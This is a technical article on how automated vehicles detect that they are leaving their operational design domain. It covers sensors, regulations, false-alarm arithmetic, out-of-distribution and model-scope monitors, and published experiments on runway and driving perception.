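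The new rules will probably not specify how accurately a vehicle has to measure its surroundings. According to session reports collected in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the drafts rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and reports from vehicles in service than on strict pass/fail tests. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS IWG* (2026) records that the working group also listed a taxonomy for describing ODDs among the items that the first versions do not address.

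### How a vehicle can know each attribute

Some attributes are far easier to determine than others.

| Source of the value | Examples | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Clock, map and position | Time of day, service area, road category | The map is out of date, or the position is a few metres off |
| Dedicated sensor | Light, air temperature, rain on the windscreen | The sensor measures something close to the attribute but not the attribute itself |
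| Learned classifier | Faded lane markings, snow on the road, density of pedestrians | The network gives the wrong answer |
| Outside the vehicle | Ice beyond the next bend, a shower over the next district | The message arrives late or not at all |

Maps suit attributes that stay in one place. The NDS Association, an industry group for digital maps, describes a system in which a server marks each road or lane as allowed or prohibited, using infrastructure data, reports from other vehicles and human supervision. A vehicle must not activate its automation on a prohibited road, and on an allowed road it must still make its own check with its sensors. This division is sensible because the vehicle's check can catch cases where the server wrongly allows a road, though not every such error. If the council raised the limit on a street from 30 to 50 km/h last week and a van hides the sign, neither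 the map nor the camera will show the new limit.

A dedicated sensor can take a measurement without a learned component, but often it doesn't measure the quantity that the ODD limits. The usual rain sensor behind a windscreen shines infrared light into the glass and measures how much escapes through drops on the surface. Its reading therefore depends on the water on the glass, and a moving car catches more drops than a parked one in the same shower. To apply a limit of 10 mm/h, the manufacturer has to convert the signal to a rainfall rate, allowing for the car's speed and when the wipers last swept the glass.

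Detecting lane markings and snow on the road usually requires a camera and a classifier. Attributes that sound trivial may require them too. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added rules for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at no more than 30 km/h. If the ODD does not allow occupants, the system may operate only when no person or animal is in the car. A seat sensor will detect an adult but may miss a cat under the seat.

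A vehicle often has to get data about conditions further along the road from outside sources. The same regulation allows valet parking systems to use sensors in the building, and requires the information to be available, compatible and secure while the system operates. One company can install and maintain the sensors in a car park, but no single company controls all the streets of a town. A shuttle that depends on the council's rain gauges therefore needs a rule for what to do when a gauge stops reporting.

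### Checking how far the sensors can see

A system can also measure how well its sensors work instead of measuring the weather. UN Regulation 157 defines the detection range as the distance at which the system can reliably recognise a target, with allowance for wear. A self-check tests this range continuously. The system's maximum permitted speed then depends on how far its sensors can reliably recognise a target in the current conditions.

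A simple calculation shows the effect on speed. If the vehicle travels at speed *v*, takes a time *t* to react and brakes at a rate *a*, it can stop within its detection range *R* when

*v* · *t* + *v*² / 2*a* ≤ *R*

A vehicle that reacts in half a second and brakes at 5 metres per second squared can stop within a sensing range of 100 metres if it is travelling at no more than about 105 km/h. If fog cuts the range to 50 metres, the maximum speed falls to 72 km/h.

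The method helps considerably when an ODD is incomplete, because it does not depend on anyone having listed the cause of a shorter detection range. Far fewer ODDs list smoke than fog, for example, but smoke also shortens the range, as does mud on the lens.

However, it needs something to detect. On an empty road, a camera that finds no vehicle within 100 metres may have a clear view or may be looking into fog. The system can use mapped landmarks instead. If the map shows a road sign 100 metres ahead but the camera doesn't detect it until 60 metres, the range for signs is probably about 60 metres. The range may be much shorter for a man in a black coat, who reflects far less light. The mirrored shop front would also pass this check, since the camera can see the reflections clearly.

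### Forecasting an exit

ISO considers monitoring necessary to forecast an approaching boundary "with sufficient time buffer", but doesn't specify how long the buffer should be. The time needed depends mostly on where the vehicle is supposed to stop. The EU's rule for the stopping manoeuvre, published on EUR-Lex, requires the vehicle to slow to a standstill in the safest possible place, normally braking at no more than 4 metres per second squared.

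At that rate, the shuttle can stop from 30 km/h in about two seconds and nine metres. If the safest place to stop is a bus bay 500 metres away, the shuttle needs a minute to reach it. A truck at 80 km/h can stop in under six seconds, but it would be standing in a live motorway lane. If the next rest area is 12 km away, the truck needs nine minutes to get there.

How much warning a vehicle gets depends on the kind of exit. CEDR, the association of European road directors, distinguishes planned from unplanned departures, and departures at a fixed location from those whose location varies. A tunnel that the ODD excludes is always in the same place, so the vehicle can use the map to plan for it well in advance. A snow shower moves, so the warning depends on how recent the weather data is. If the latest radar image shows a shower 6 km away and approaching at 10 metres a second, it will arrive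 ten minutes after the image was taken. If the image is already five minutes old, only five minutes remain, which is plenty for the shuttle but too little for the truck. A vehicle may get no warning of a fog bank behind a bend.

The EU regulation requires the ADS to anticipate exits but ties the manoeuvre to the moment the ADS reaches the boundary. A truck that waits for that moment will complete the manoeuvre outside its ODD. The manufacturer can avoid this by having the truck start earlier when a forecast allows it. Otherwise the truck has to drive in heavy snow for up to nine minutes, the length of its slowest manoeuvre, and the team should test its networks for that period even though the ODD excludes heavy snow.

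### Time limits and flicker

ISO's example of "up to 2 min of heavy rainfall" doesn't specify how to time rain that eases and returns. Suppose heavy rain falls for 110 seconds, eases for 20 and returns for another 110. If the timer resets whenever the rain eases, the shuttle has stayed inside its ODD, although 220 of the last 240 seconds were heavy rain. If the timer adds the periods together, the shuttle left its ODD ten seconds into the second burst. The ODD definition has to specify which rule applies, for example "no more than 2 minutes of heavy rain in any 10 minutes".

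The sensor's averaging time adds to the delay. PAS 1883 puts the start of heavy rain at 7.6 mm/h. If a dry spell ends with sudden rain of 10 mm/h, a one-minute running average takes 46 seconds to reach 7.6 mm/h. The two-minute allowance starts only then, so the shuttle drives in heavy rain for 2 minutes and 46 seconds before it begins to stop. The pedestrian detector has to work throughout, so the team still has to test it in heavy rain.

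Readings that fluctuate around a limit make the shuttle repeatedly leave and re-enter its ODD. With a limit of 10 mm/h and successive readings of 9.8, 10.3, 9.9 and 10.1, it would leave twice in four minutes. Engineers usually deal with this by using two thresholds, which is called hysteresis. The shuttle might stop above 10 mm/h and start again only below 7 mm/h. Between the two thresholds, whether it may drive depends on whether it has already stopped. Shakeri's definition then no longer describes what the shuttle does, because it uses only the current conditions to determine whether the vehicle is inside its ODD. The simplest remedy is to keep the ODD limit at 10 mm/h and treat 7 mm/h as a stricter operating rule for restarting.

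The European Commission's rules for valet parking cover flicker. If a car only appears to leave its ODD, for instance because of a temporary error in its position estimate, it may continue its trip as soon as it confirms that it is inside. This is practical in a car park, but the car has to act before it can confirm that it never left. If it waits half a second for a better position estimate, it travels about 4 metres at 30 km/h and 18 metres at 130 km/h.

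### The classifier needs a domain of its own

Suppose the shuttle recognises snowfall with a second network, which labels each camera image "snow" or "no snow". This network is also a learned component, so its answers can be trusted only in the conditions its makers designed and tested it for. If all its training images of snow come from daytime, it may miss snow at night. The manufacturer can restrict it to daylight, but then the shuttle has to check that it is daylight before relying on it. If a third network did that, it would need its own ODD, and so on without end.

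In practice, the regress can stop at an attribute that the vehicle measures without a learned component. A clock and a light sensor can establish that it is daylight, and an engineer can test a light sensor over its whole range on a bench. The shuttle would then have a short chain, in which the pedestrian detector depends on the snow classifier and the snow classifier depends on the light sensor.

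Other branches are harder to end. The snow classifier also needs a clean lens, and the obvious way to detect dirt on the lens is to look for it in the images. Washing the lens at every stop may be better, since it avoids having to detect the dirt.

The snow classifier has to work in snow, which is outside the shuttle's ODD. Kaakai and colleagues allow each component its own ODD, and here the classifier's must be larger than the shuttle's. A team that collects images only from inside the shuttle's ODD will have no snow images for training or testing the classifier. It also has to collect images of snow and of every other excluded condition that only a classifier can recognise. Excluding these conditions narrows the range of inputs that the pedestrian detector must handle, but its monitor must still handle the wider range.

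The monitor's task is easier, though, because snow usually fills the whole image and lasts for minutes, whereas a pedestrian may occupy a few dozen pixels for a second. A camera that takes 30 images a second lets the classifier check for snow 1,800 times a minute. But as with Pai's taxiway signs, a vote over many images helps mainly with brief errors, because a drop of water on the lens or the glare of a street lamp can affect all 1,800 images in the same way.

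### Why most alarms can be false

A classifier can be very accurate and still produce mostly false alarms, because ODD exits are rare. Suppose a fleet of shuttles spends 1 hour in 500 outside its ODD. The detector raises an alarm in 99% of those hours, and also in 1% of the hours inside. Over 50,000 hours of service, the results would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the ODD | 99 | 1 | 100 |
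| Inside the ODD | 499 | 49,401 | 49,900 |
| Total | 598 | 49,402 | 50,000 |

Only 99 of the 598 alarms (about 17%) are real. The other 499 come from the far larger number of hours when nothing was wrong.

This rate of false alarms may be unacceptable because stopping disrupts the service. A fleet of 20 shuttles that each run for 12 hours a day would have about three alarms a day, most of them needless. Each one leaves passengers waiting and a vehicle standing in or beside the traffic. Under the EU regulation, the vehicle may leave its minimal risk condition only after its own checks or an operator confirm that the cause has gone.

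The operator will be tempted to make the detector less sensitive to reduce false alarms, but it would then miss more exits. Suppose a new setting cuts the false alarm rate to 0.1% and the detection rate to 80%. Now 80 of about 130 alarms are real, but the detector misses 20 of the hours the shuttles spend outside their ODD, instead of one.

A second detector can help if its errors are unrelated to the first one's. If both have the original error rates and the shuttle stops only when both raise an alarm, about 95% of alarms are real, and the share of missed exits rises from 1% to 2%. The errors of a camera and a rain gauge in the town might be nearly unrelated, but those of two cameras behind the same wet windscreen would not be.

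The share of alarms that are real also depends on the season. In a snowy month with 1 hour in 20 outside the ODD, about 84% of the original detector's alarms would be real. A single annual figure for false alarms would therefore mislead control room staff, who could reasonably be more suspicious of an alarm in July than of one in January.

The calculation covers only one detector making one decision per hour. If 20 attribute detectors each had a 1% chance of a false alarm in an hour and their errors were independent, at least one would raise a false alarm in about 18% of hours. If the 1% error rate applied to each image instead, a single detector checking ten images a second would raise a false alarm every ten seconds on average. An accuracy figure for a weather classifier is therefore of little use for planning a service without the period it applies to.

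### A safety argument for trucks

A safety argument sets out why a manufacturer believes its system is safe and links each claim to evidence. In *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026) apply this to the case where a self-driving truck travelling between logistics centres leaves its ODD. The ODD includes motorways and slip roads and excludes heavy snowfall. They accept that the truck will inevitably leave its ODD on public roads, so the main claim is that it causes no unreasonable risk when it does.

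They support it with three narrower claims:

1. The truck determines the values of its ODD attributes correctly, here the road type and snowfall.
2. It compares them with the permitted values and classifies an exit as an exit.
3. That classification actually leads to a minimal risk manoeuvre.

The team started with a general pattern that lacked the third claim, and they added it for the truck. They point out that such a gap suggests a flaw in the pattern itself, which other projects would inherit. The claim is easy to overlook because someone concerned with detection may take the response for granted.

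Loba and colleagues propose safety performance indicators, which measure whether a claim still holds after the trucks enter service. For snowfall, the indicator could be the false negative rate, the share of heavy snow cases that the truck fails to detect. For the third claim, it could be how often a manoeuvre that the system starts ends in a minimal risk condition. If an indicator crosses its threshold, the manufacturer might revise the threshold, restrict the ODD or change the sensors.

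Revising the threshold is the weakest of these responses. If trucks miss 3% of heavy snow and the manufacturer raises the permitted rate from 1% to 4%, the claim is true again but the trucks are no safer. The team recognises that a low detection rate can directly increase the remaining risk, so changing the threshold should require a reason other than that the trucks exceeded it.

The false negative rate is also hard to measure, because a truck that misses the snow does not record the miss. The company needs another source, such as weather stations along the route or people who review stored video. It also needs about 300 independent hours of heavy snow without a miss to show with 95% confidence that the truck misses fewer than 1% of such hours. If heavy snow occurs in 1 hour in 500, that requires 150,000 hours of driving, and more in practice because successive hours of one storm are hardly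 independent.

The example is deliberately small and includes no measured rates. Its three claims also set no time limit, so a truck that needed ten minutes to recognise heavy snow might satisfy all three. A complete argument would need a fourth claim, that the truck recognises an exit soon enough to reach a safe place.

### Limits that vehicles met on the road

Many of the best-documented cases involve Level 2 driver assistance, in which a person has to supervise the car constantly. The UN's rules for such systems, reproduced on EUR-Lex, allow for the possibility that a system may be unable to recognise certain environmental conditions. The driver is expected to stay in control, and therefore has to act as the ODD monitor.

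In March 2019, a Tesla Model 3 struck a truck's trailer that was crossing a highway in Delray Beach, Florida, and the car's driver died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the driver had switched on Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system, about ten seconds earlier. Tesla had designed Autopilot for limited-access roads, but this highway had crossing traffic. In its 2020 report, the NTSB attributed the crash to the truck driver's failure to give way and the car driver's inattention. It listed Tesla's failure to limit Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for as a contributing factor. The NTSB had recommended such limits to manufacturers in 2017, after a similar fatal crash near Williston, Florida. Tesla maintained that ODD limits do not apply to a Level 2 system, because the driver decides where to use it.

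The car at Delray Beach did not enforce its stated limit. Road category is among the easiest attributes to check, since a map and a satellite position are usually enough. The case is therefore evidence about a design decision, with little bearing on how hard it is to measure an ODD.

Visibility is harder to measure. In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's Full Self-Driving, which is also a driver assistance system despite its name, after four crashes in which a car had entered an area where conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust reduced visibility. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian. NHTSA wanted to know whether the system could detect reduced visibility and respond appropriately. Tesla's manuals warn that poor visibility can impair the system, but the warning is too general for a program to check, whatever the cars' cameras could detect.

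Driverless taxis cannot rely on a driver to fill such gaps. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco disabled many traffic lights, and some of Waymo's taxis stopped in the street and added to the congestion. Waymo says its cars recognise a dark signal and treat the junction as a four-way stop, but sometimes send a request to a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests came in faster than the staff could answer them.

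Each car had correctly measured the condition in front of it and could handle one dark signal. The limit that mattered, apparently unstated, was on how many cars could ask for help at once. PAS 1883 and ISO 34503 have no attribute for this, and a single car could not have measured the number of simultaneous requests with its own sensors. The control room could have done so by counting the requests in the queue.

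## Detecting an exit from the network's own inputs

A monitor can also use out-of-distribution detection, which examines only the images the network receives, without the map or the rain gauge. If the current image resembles the training images, the monitor accepts the network's answer. Otherwise, it treats the image as a sign that the vehicle has left its ODD.

Detecting an exit from the network's own inputs appeals to the maker of the town shuttle because nobody has to list the conditions first and the camera is already on board. Smoke can make an image look unfamiliar even if no taxonomy mentions smoke. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, a review from the University of York (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025), describes recognising ODD violations as the job of out-of-distribution detection. But an unfamiliar image and an ODD exit are different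 events, and one often happens without the other.

### Scoring an image by the network's confidence

Suppose the shuttle has a network that sorts road users into pedestrians, cyclists and cars. For each image, its last layer produces one number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits *f*₁, *f*₂ and *f*₃ into shares that add up to 1:

*p_k* = exp(*f_k*) / Σ exp(*f_c*)

The simplest detector uses the largest softmax probability as its score and raises an alarm when the score is low. A later variant, the energy score, is the logarithm of the softmax denominator.

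| Object | Logits (pedestrian, cyclist, car) | Largest share | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman at a crossing | 6, 2, 1 | 0.98 | 6.02 |
| Horse and rider | 2, 1.5, 1 | 0.51 | 2.68 |
| Carnival float | 0, −4, −5 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

Both scores pick out the horse and rider. The float gets the same softmax share as the woman, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The energy score also depends on the size of the logits, so it is much lower for the float than for the woman.

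The team can set the threshold from held-back data, as in the kernel method. If 950 of 1,000 held-back familiar images score above the threshold, the false alarm rate for similar images is about 5%.

### Scoring an image by distance

A network's inner layers also produce numbers, called features, which describe the image in a form the network finds useful. A distance-based detector works in four steps:

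1. The team runs the training images through the network and records the features in a late layer.
2. It computes the mean μ_j and the standard deviation σ_j of each feature.
3. In operation, the detector measures how far the features *z_j* of a new image are from those means.
4. It raises an alarm if the distance exceeds a threshold, which the team sets from held-back images as before.

If the features vary independently, the distance is

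*d* = √(Σ ((*z_j* − μ_j) / σ_j)²)

Suppose one feature has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, and another has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 0.5. A new image with the values 12 and 5.5 is one standard deviation from the first mean and three from the second, so *d* is √10, or about 3.2. The full version, the Mahalanobis distance, also accounts for correlations between features. The kernel method also measured closeness, but between operating conditions such as rain and speed.

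### How researchers measure the errors

The most common measure is the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen familiar image gets a higher familiarity score than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5. If three familiar images score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 and two unfamiliar ones score 0.7 and 0.3, the familiar image scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83.

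The AUROC is calculated without setting a threshold, so an operator cannot use it to estimate how many alarms to expect. The FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar images that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. Even a detector with a perfect FPR95 of zero rejects 5% of familiar images at that threshold, which is three false alarms a minute if it checks one familiar image a second. The AUPR depends on the mix of familiar and unfamiliar images in the test set, so it changes when unfamiliar images become rarer, as the share of real alarms did for the snow detector.

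Keser, Orhan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving*, tested detectors on 12 driving datasets. The detectors used features from four large general-purpose image models, including CLIP and DINOv2, rather than the driving network's own. The researchers used five methods to model the distribution of these features in the training images of Cityscapes, a collection of city street scenes. The methods ranged from measuring similarity to the average image to using a neural network that estimates probability density. They then tested whether the detectors could separate new Cityscapes images from images with added fog, different light or unexpected objects on the road.

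These detectors did better than seven existing methods. Discarding the images with the worst scores also improved the results of a second network, which labels each pixel as road, car and so on. Unfamiliarity is therefore a useful warning of error. But Keser and colleagues set the threshold with a few unfamiliar images as well as familiar ones, so someone still had to guess what unfamiliar images might look like.

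Recognising bad weather is harder than these results may suggest. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* (2026) reports an AUROC of about 0.83 for telling normal driving images from ones in adverse conditions. This means that, given one image of each kind, the detector ranks them in the wrong order about one time in six.

The labels in such tests come from the datasets, not from an ODD. A foggy Cityscapes image counts as unfamiliar even for a vehicle whose ODD permits fog. The driving benchmarks used in *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) count animals and unusual vehicles as unknown objects, but PAS 1883 lists animals among the ordinary types of traffic agent.

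### Four combinations of domain and familiarity

Familiar and unfamiliar images both occur on either side of the ODD's boundary, which gives four combinations:

| | Familiar image | Unfamiliar image |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the ODD | The shuttle is on a dry 30 km/h street at noon, as in thousands of training images | The shuttle is on the same street at night, but the team filmed only by day |
| Outside the ODD | The shuttle is on a 50 km/h street that looks like a 30 km/h one, or an aircraft is just outside its landing cone and the runway looks normal | Snow is falling on the shuttle's street, but all the training images are from summer |

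*Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (2026) lists three typical shifts: driving at night after training at noon, the first snow after a summer-only dataset, and an animal entering the road. All three can produce unfamiliar images, but only the snow takes the shuttle outside its ODD, which includes night and does not exclude animals.

Suppose that in 10,000 minutes of service, the shuttle spends 9,000 inside its ODD with familiar images, 600 inside with unfamiliar ones, 300 outside with familiar ones and 100 outside with unfamiliar ones. A perfect out-of-distribution detector raises an alarm in 700 minutes. The shuttle is outside its ODD in only 100 of those, and the detector misses the other 300 minutes outside. A better detector would not remove these errors, because they occur wherever the familiarity of the images does not match the ODD boundary.

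Using only an ODD monitor leads to the opposite error. A perfect monitor raises an alarm in exactly the 400 minutes outside the ODD, but it lets the network keep driving during 600 minutes of unfamiliar images. The network may handle some of these images correctly, but the team has little evidence that it will.

In the diagram that Hodge and colleagues use for these ideas, all the data that the model has learned lies inside the ODD. The diagram therefore omits inputs that are outside the ODD but familiar to the network. Their example of an input from outside is a Chinese traffic sign seen by a car developed for Europe. Many Chinese signs would look strange to the network, but a Chinese speed limit sign is a number in a red circle, much like a European one. The network could classify it with high confidence and the detector would accept it, even though the car is outside its ODD.

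Their other two examples show why the categories are still useful. A rare European sign that appears in only a few training images is inside the ODD but poorly covered by the data. Another sign may appear in plenty of images, but the model fails to learn it because of how the team trained the model. More data might fix the first problem but not necessarily the second.

### What no detector can learn from familiar data alone

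A detector normally learns from familiar images only, but must recognise unfamiliar ones of any kind. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, prove that this is impossible without assumptions about the data. They call detection learnable if some algorithm, trained on familiar data alone, approaches the lowest achievable error rate as the data grows, for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions that might occur.

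The first obstacle is overlap. Suppose a fifth of the images from the shuttle's 30 km/h streets look exactly like images from 50 km/h streets, and all images from outside the ODD are of this kind. The detector must either accept or reject the shared images. If a share α of the images in operation comes from outside, the two choices have these error rates:

accept: α  reject: 0.2 × (1 − α)

Accepting is much better when 1% of images come from outside the operational design domain (1% errors against 19.8%), but rejecting is better when half do (10% against 50%). The training data contains no outside images, so no amount of it can show which case applies.

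Detection can be impossible even when familiar and unfamiliar data don't overlap, because a finite set of examples always leaves gaps where unfamiliar data might lie. Fang and colleagues prove this for detectors of limited complexity. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) extends the proof to detectors of any complexity and allows the amount of data needed to differ from case to case.

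Both papers also identify assumptions that make detection learnable. A written ODD provides few of them:

| Sufficient assumptions | Does an ODD provide them? |
|---|---|
| A minimum distance separates familiar from unfamiliar data | Rarely, because a limit of 10 mm/h puts nearly identical images on either side |
| There is no overlap, the number of possible inputs is finite, and the network is large enough | Digital images are finite in number, but some overlap |
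| There is no overlap, and the density of the familiar or the unfamiliar data varies smoothly | No, because an ODD states ranges and not densities |
| There is no overlap, and the familiar data has a density and fills a region without dents or holes | No, because the average of two street photographs is a double exposure and not a street |
| There are finitely many familiar distributions, and for each, one detector does nearly as well as possible on familiar data and on every kind of unfamiliar data | No, because overlap forces a trade-off between the two |

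Even without overlap, the finite number of images does not help in practice. An algorithm can then succeed by memorising every image that occurs, but there are far too many possible images to memorise.

An engineer can leave a gap between familiar and unfamiliar data. If the shuttle's ODD stops at light rain and the detector only has to recognise cloudbursts, the two sets of images differ clearly, but the detector provides no guarantee in moderate and heavy rain. Consistent with experience, Fang and colleagues find that detection is learnable when unfamiliar images differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style, a description that fits a snowstorm better than slightly heavier rain.

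These are worst-case results, and Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may work because real data and benchmarks have convenient properties. That is plausible, but a manufacturer would have to show that its own data has these properties. Switching to another measure doesn't avoid the problem. Fang, Li and colleagues prove similar limits for the AUROC in a longer version of their paper, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), and advise against expecting one algorithm to work everywhere.

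An ODD helps by listing the conditions it excludes. The team can then train an ordinary classifier on examples from inside and outside the ODD, as with the shuttle's snow classifier. The impossibility results no longer apply in the same way, because they assume that the algorithm is trained only on familiar examples. For conditions that nobody listed, the team still has only familiar data to train on.

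### Should the monitor look for errors instead?

In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) object to monitors that target unfamiliar inputs, because an operator wants to reject wrong answers however familiar the image looks. They call the set of inputs on which a network is right its model scope, and argue that researchers should judge monitors by how well they reject inputs outside it.

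Part of their case is that "unfamiliar" has no clear meaning. When they brightened small photographs of animals and vehicles in three steps, one network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. There is no clear step at which the photographs became out-of-distribution, although the network's errors can be counted at every step by checking its answers against the labels.

They then tested what a perfect out-of-distribution detector would achieve. They could simulate its decisions because they knew which dataset each image came from. They did this for 27 sets of unfamiliar images and two network designs. These images showed new kinds of object, had changes such as blur, or contained small alterations made to fool the network.

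New kinds of object are the easiest case, because a network that can only answer "cat" or "dog" is always wrong about a frog. Even with these, the perfect detector typically missed more than 7% of the network's errors, since the network also makes mistakes on familiar images. It missed more with the other two kinds, and also rejected many correct answers. When the team ranked six real monitors, the order depended on whether it scored them on detecting unfamiliar images or on detecting the network's errors.

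Their definition also led to a small improvement. A monitor usually learns what is normal from all the training images, including those that the network gets wrong. Removing those images raised the share of errors that one monitor caught from 75% to 77%, and about 68% of its alarms were still justified.

The objection is convincing about what the pedestrian detector needs, but an error monitor is limited too. If the network only has to decide whether there is a pedestrian, reversing every answer that a perfect monitor flagged as wrong would give perfect pedestrian detection. In practice, the monitor has to rely on signs of error, which can fail in the same conditions as the network.

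Valentin, Beyer Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, look for signs of an exit in the internal signals of a network that locates the corners of a runway. They break these signals into 512 components. Some respond in the same way to images from different simulators and satellite sources, and the team takes these to represent the runway rather than haze or colour. A simple classifier then uses 34 components to judge whether the network has found enough of the features it needs, a check that an image well inside the ODD can still fail. The classifier reached an AUROC of 0.96, but on an artificial dataset. The team's label "out of model scope" refers to missing features and does not directly indicate a wrong answer.

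### Three monitors for one landing system

Dario and colleagues tried all three approaches on the network that finds runways in landing images. They trained it on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways, tuned it on 1,458 images of five other runways, and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 more. Keeping the runways separate matters because images of the same runway are so similar that the network could partly rely on memorized answers.

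- The ODD monitor checks the aircraft's recorded position and attitude against the landing cone. It does not use the image.
- The out-of-distribution monitor computes the brightness, colour saturation, edge content and entropy (a measure of how varied the pixel values are) of each image. It rejects the image if any of the four is in the extreme tails of the training distribution, for example the outermost 1%.
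- The model-scope monitor examines the features in the network's last layer before the output. During training, it encloses the features of correct detections in boxes. In operation, it rejects a detection whose features fall outside every box.

The first two monitors run before the network and the third runs after it. The team counted an image as an error if the network missed the runway or reported one in the wrong place. It applied a strict standard, requiring the overlap between the predicted and true outlines to be at least 70% of the total area they covered.

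They used three measures, each a share of all test images. Safety gain is the share that the network gets wrong and the monitor rejects, residual hazard is the share that the network gets wrong and the monitor accepts, and availability cost is the share that the network gets right and the monitor rejects. The last column of the table can be calculated from the others.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Error rate among accepted images |
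|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Out-of-distribution | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Model-scope | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| ODD and out-of-distribution | 7.4% | 12.7% | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| ODD and model-scope | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
| Out-of-distribution and model-scope | 7.1% | 13.1% | 20.2% | 18.0% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

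Together, the three monitors rejected almost half of the errors. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other, because the combined gains come close to the sum of the separate ones. But the monitors also rejected 41% of all images. Rejecting that many at random would have caught 41% of the errors, amounting to 8.2% of all images, compared with the 9.7% the monitors caught. The error rate among accepted images fell only from 20.2% to 17.7%, and adding the out-of-distribution monitor to the other two did not lower it further. Dario and colleagues consider the availability too low for safety-critical use.

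The table makes the ODD monitor look worse than it is, though. The monitor correctly rejected 20.5% of the images because the aircraft was outside the cone. The network was right about most of those images, so rejecting them counts as lost availability, even though the system was never meant to operate there. The network failed on 22% of the images outside the cone and 20% of those inside, so the boundary did little to predict its failures.

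In the second experiment, the team ran the out-of-distribution and model-scope monitors on the damaged copies of these images, which the position check cannot detect. This is a selection of the results:

| Damage | Images with errors | Out-of-distribution monitor: errors rejected | Correct answers rejected | Model-scope monitor: errors rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
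| Weak fog | 24.2% | 8.9% | 31.1% | 5.0% | 7.6% |
| Strong fog | 29.3% | 28.1% | 66.6% | 8.0% | 9.0% |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6% | 6.0% | 13.4% | 6.2% | 10.8% |
| Strong random noise | 81.6% | 81.6% | 18.4% | 4.7% | 8.5% |

With strong noise, the out-of-distribution monitor rejected every image, while the model-scope monitor detected only about one error in 17. Noise that degrades the network's answers also seems to degrade the features the model-scope monitor uses to detect errors. Frosted blur nearly doubled the network's error rate, but the out-of-distribution monitor still rejected about 19% of images, the same share as without the blur. The blur apparently hardly changed the four measurements this monitor uses.

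Fog is the best case for using an out-of-distribution monitor to detect an ODD exit, because the written ODD excludes fog and the system has no fog sensor. The monitor rejected 95% of the images with strong fog but only 40% of those with weak fog. It also rejected 19% of the undamaged images. It could serve as a backup for a visibility sensor, but as the only fog detector it would miss most of the weak fog.

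### Why a system still needs an ODD monitor

An ODD monitor can use a position receiver, a clock or a thermometer, which keep working when the camera image is noisy. Its rules are also simple enough for an engineer to verify. It can predict an exit from a map or a weather report, whereas an error monitor can detect one only after the images change. When heavy snow is ten minutes ahead, the images are still clear.

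The ODD also protects against failures outside the network. The shuttle may detect every pedestrian on an icy street and still be unable to stop for them. An error monitor for the pedestrian detector would correctly raise no alarm, even though the shuttle should not be driving.

A system can also use the measured conditions to interpret the network's uncertainty. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, do this for a self-parking car. They start from a hazard, such as failing to detect a pedestrian, and trace its possible causes back to conditions such as fog, rain, low sun and speed. They then connect these conditions in a Bayesian network, a graph in which each variable has a table of probabilities that depend on its causes.

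The graph also includes how much of the training data covers the relevant scenarios, and the network's own uncertainty. To estimate the latter, they use Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network on the same image several times with different parts randomly switched off. If the answers vary widely, the network is uncertain. Suppose the chance of a correct detection were as follows:

| | Answers agree | Answers vary |
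|---|---|---|
| Clear air | 99% | 90% |
| Fog | 85% | 50% |

If the answers agree and the car estimates a 30% chance of fog, the overall confidence is 0.7 × 99% + 0.3 × 85%, or about 95%. The same agreement justifies less confidence in fog, which the network's own uncertainty would not show. The method also avoids a sudden change in confidence at the ODD limit.

Experts first estimate the probabilities and can later refine them with simulation data. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance demonstrate the calculation in a driving simulator but report no figures for its accuracy. Their measure of data coverage is also questionable. It divides the number of relevant images by the size of the dataset, so 200 foggy images among 10,000 give a coverage of 2%. Adding 10,000 images of clear weather halves that figure, although the dataset still contains the same number of foggy images.

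They also use simulation runs to learn new limits for the ODD. One of the resulting rules admits a car at more than 56 km/h in heavy rain only when the fog value is below about 2,600. Their list of attributes measures fog by visibility in metres. If the rule uses the same measure, it admits the car in thicker fog but not in clearer air. An engineer should therefore read such rules before a vehicle uses them.

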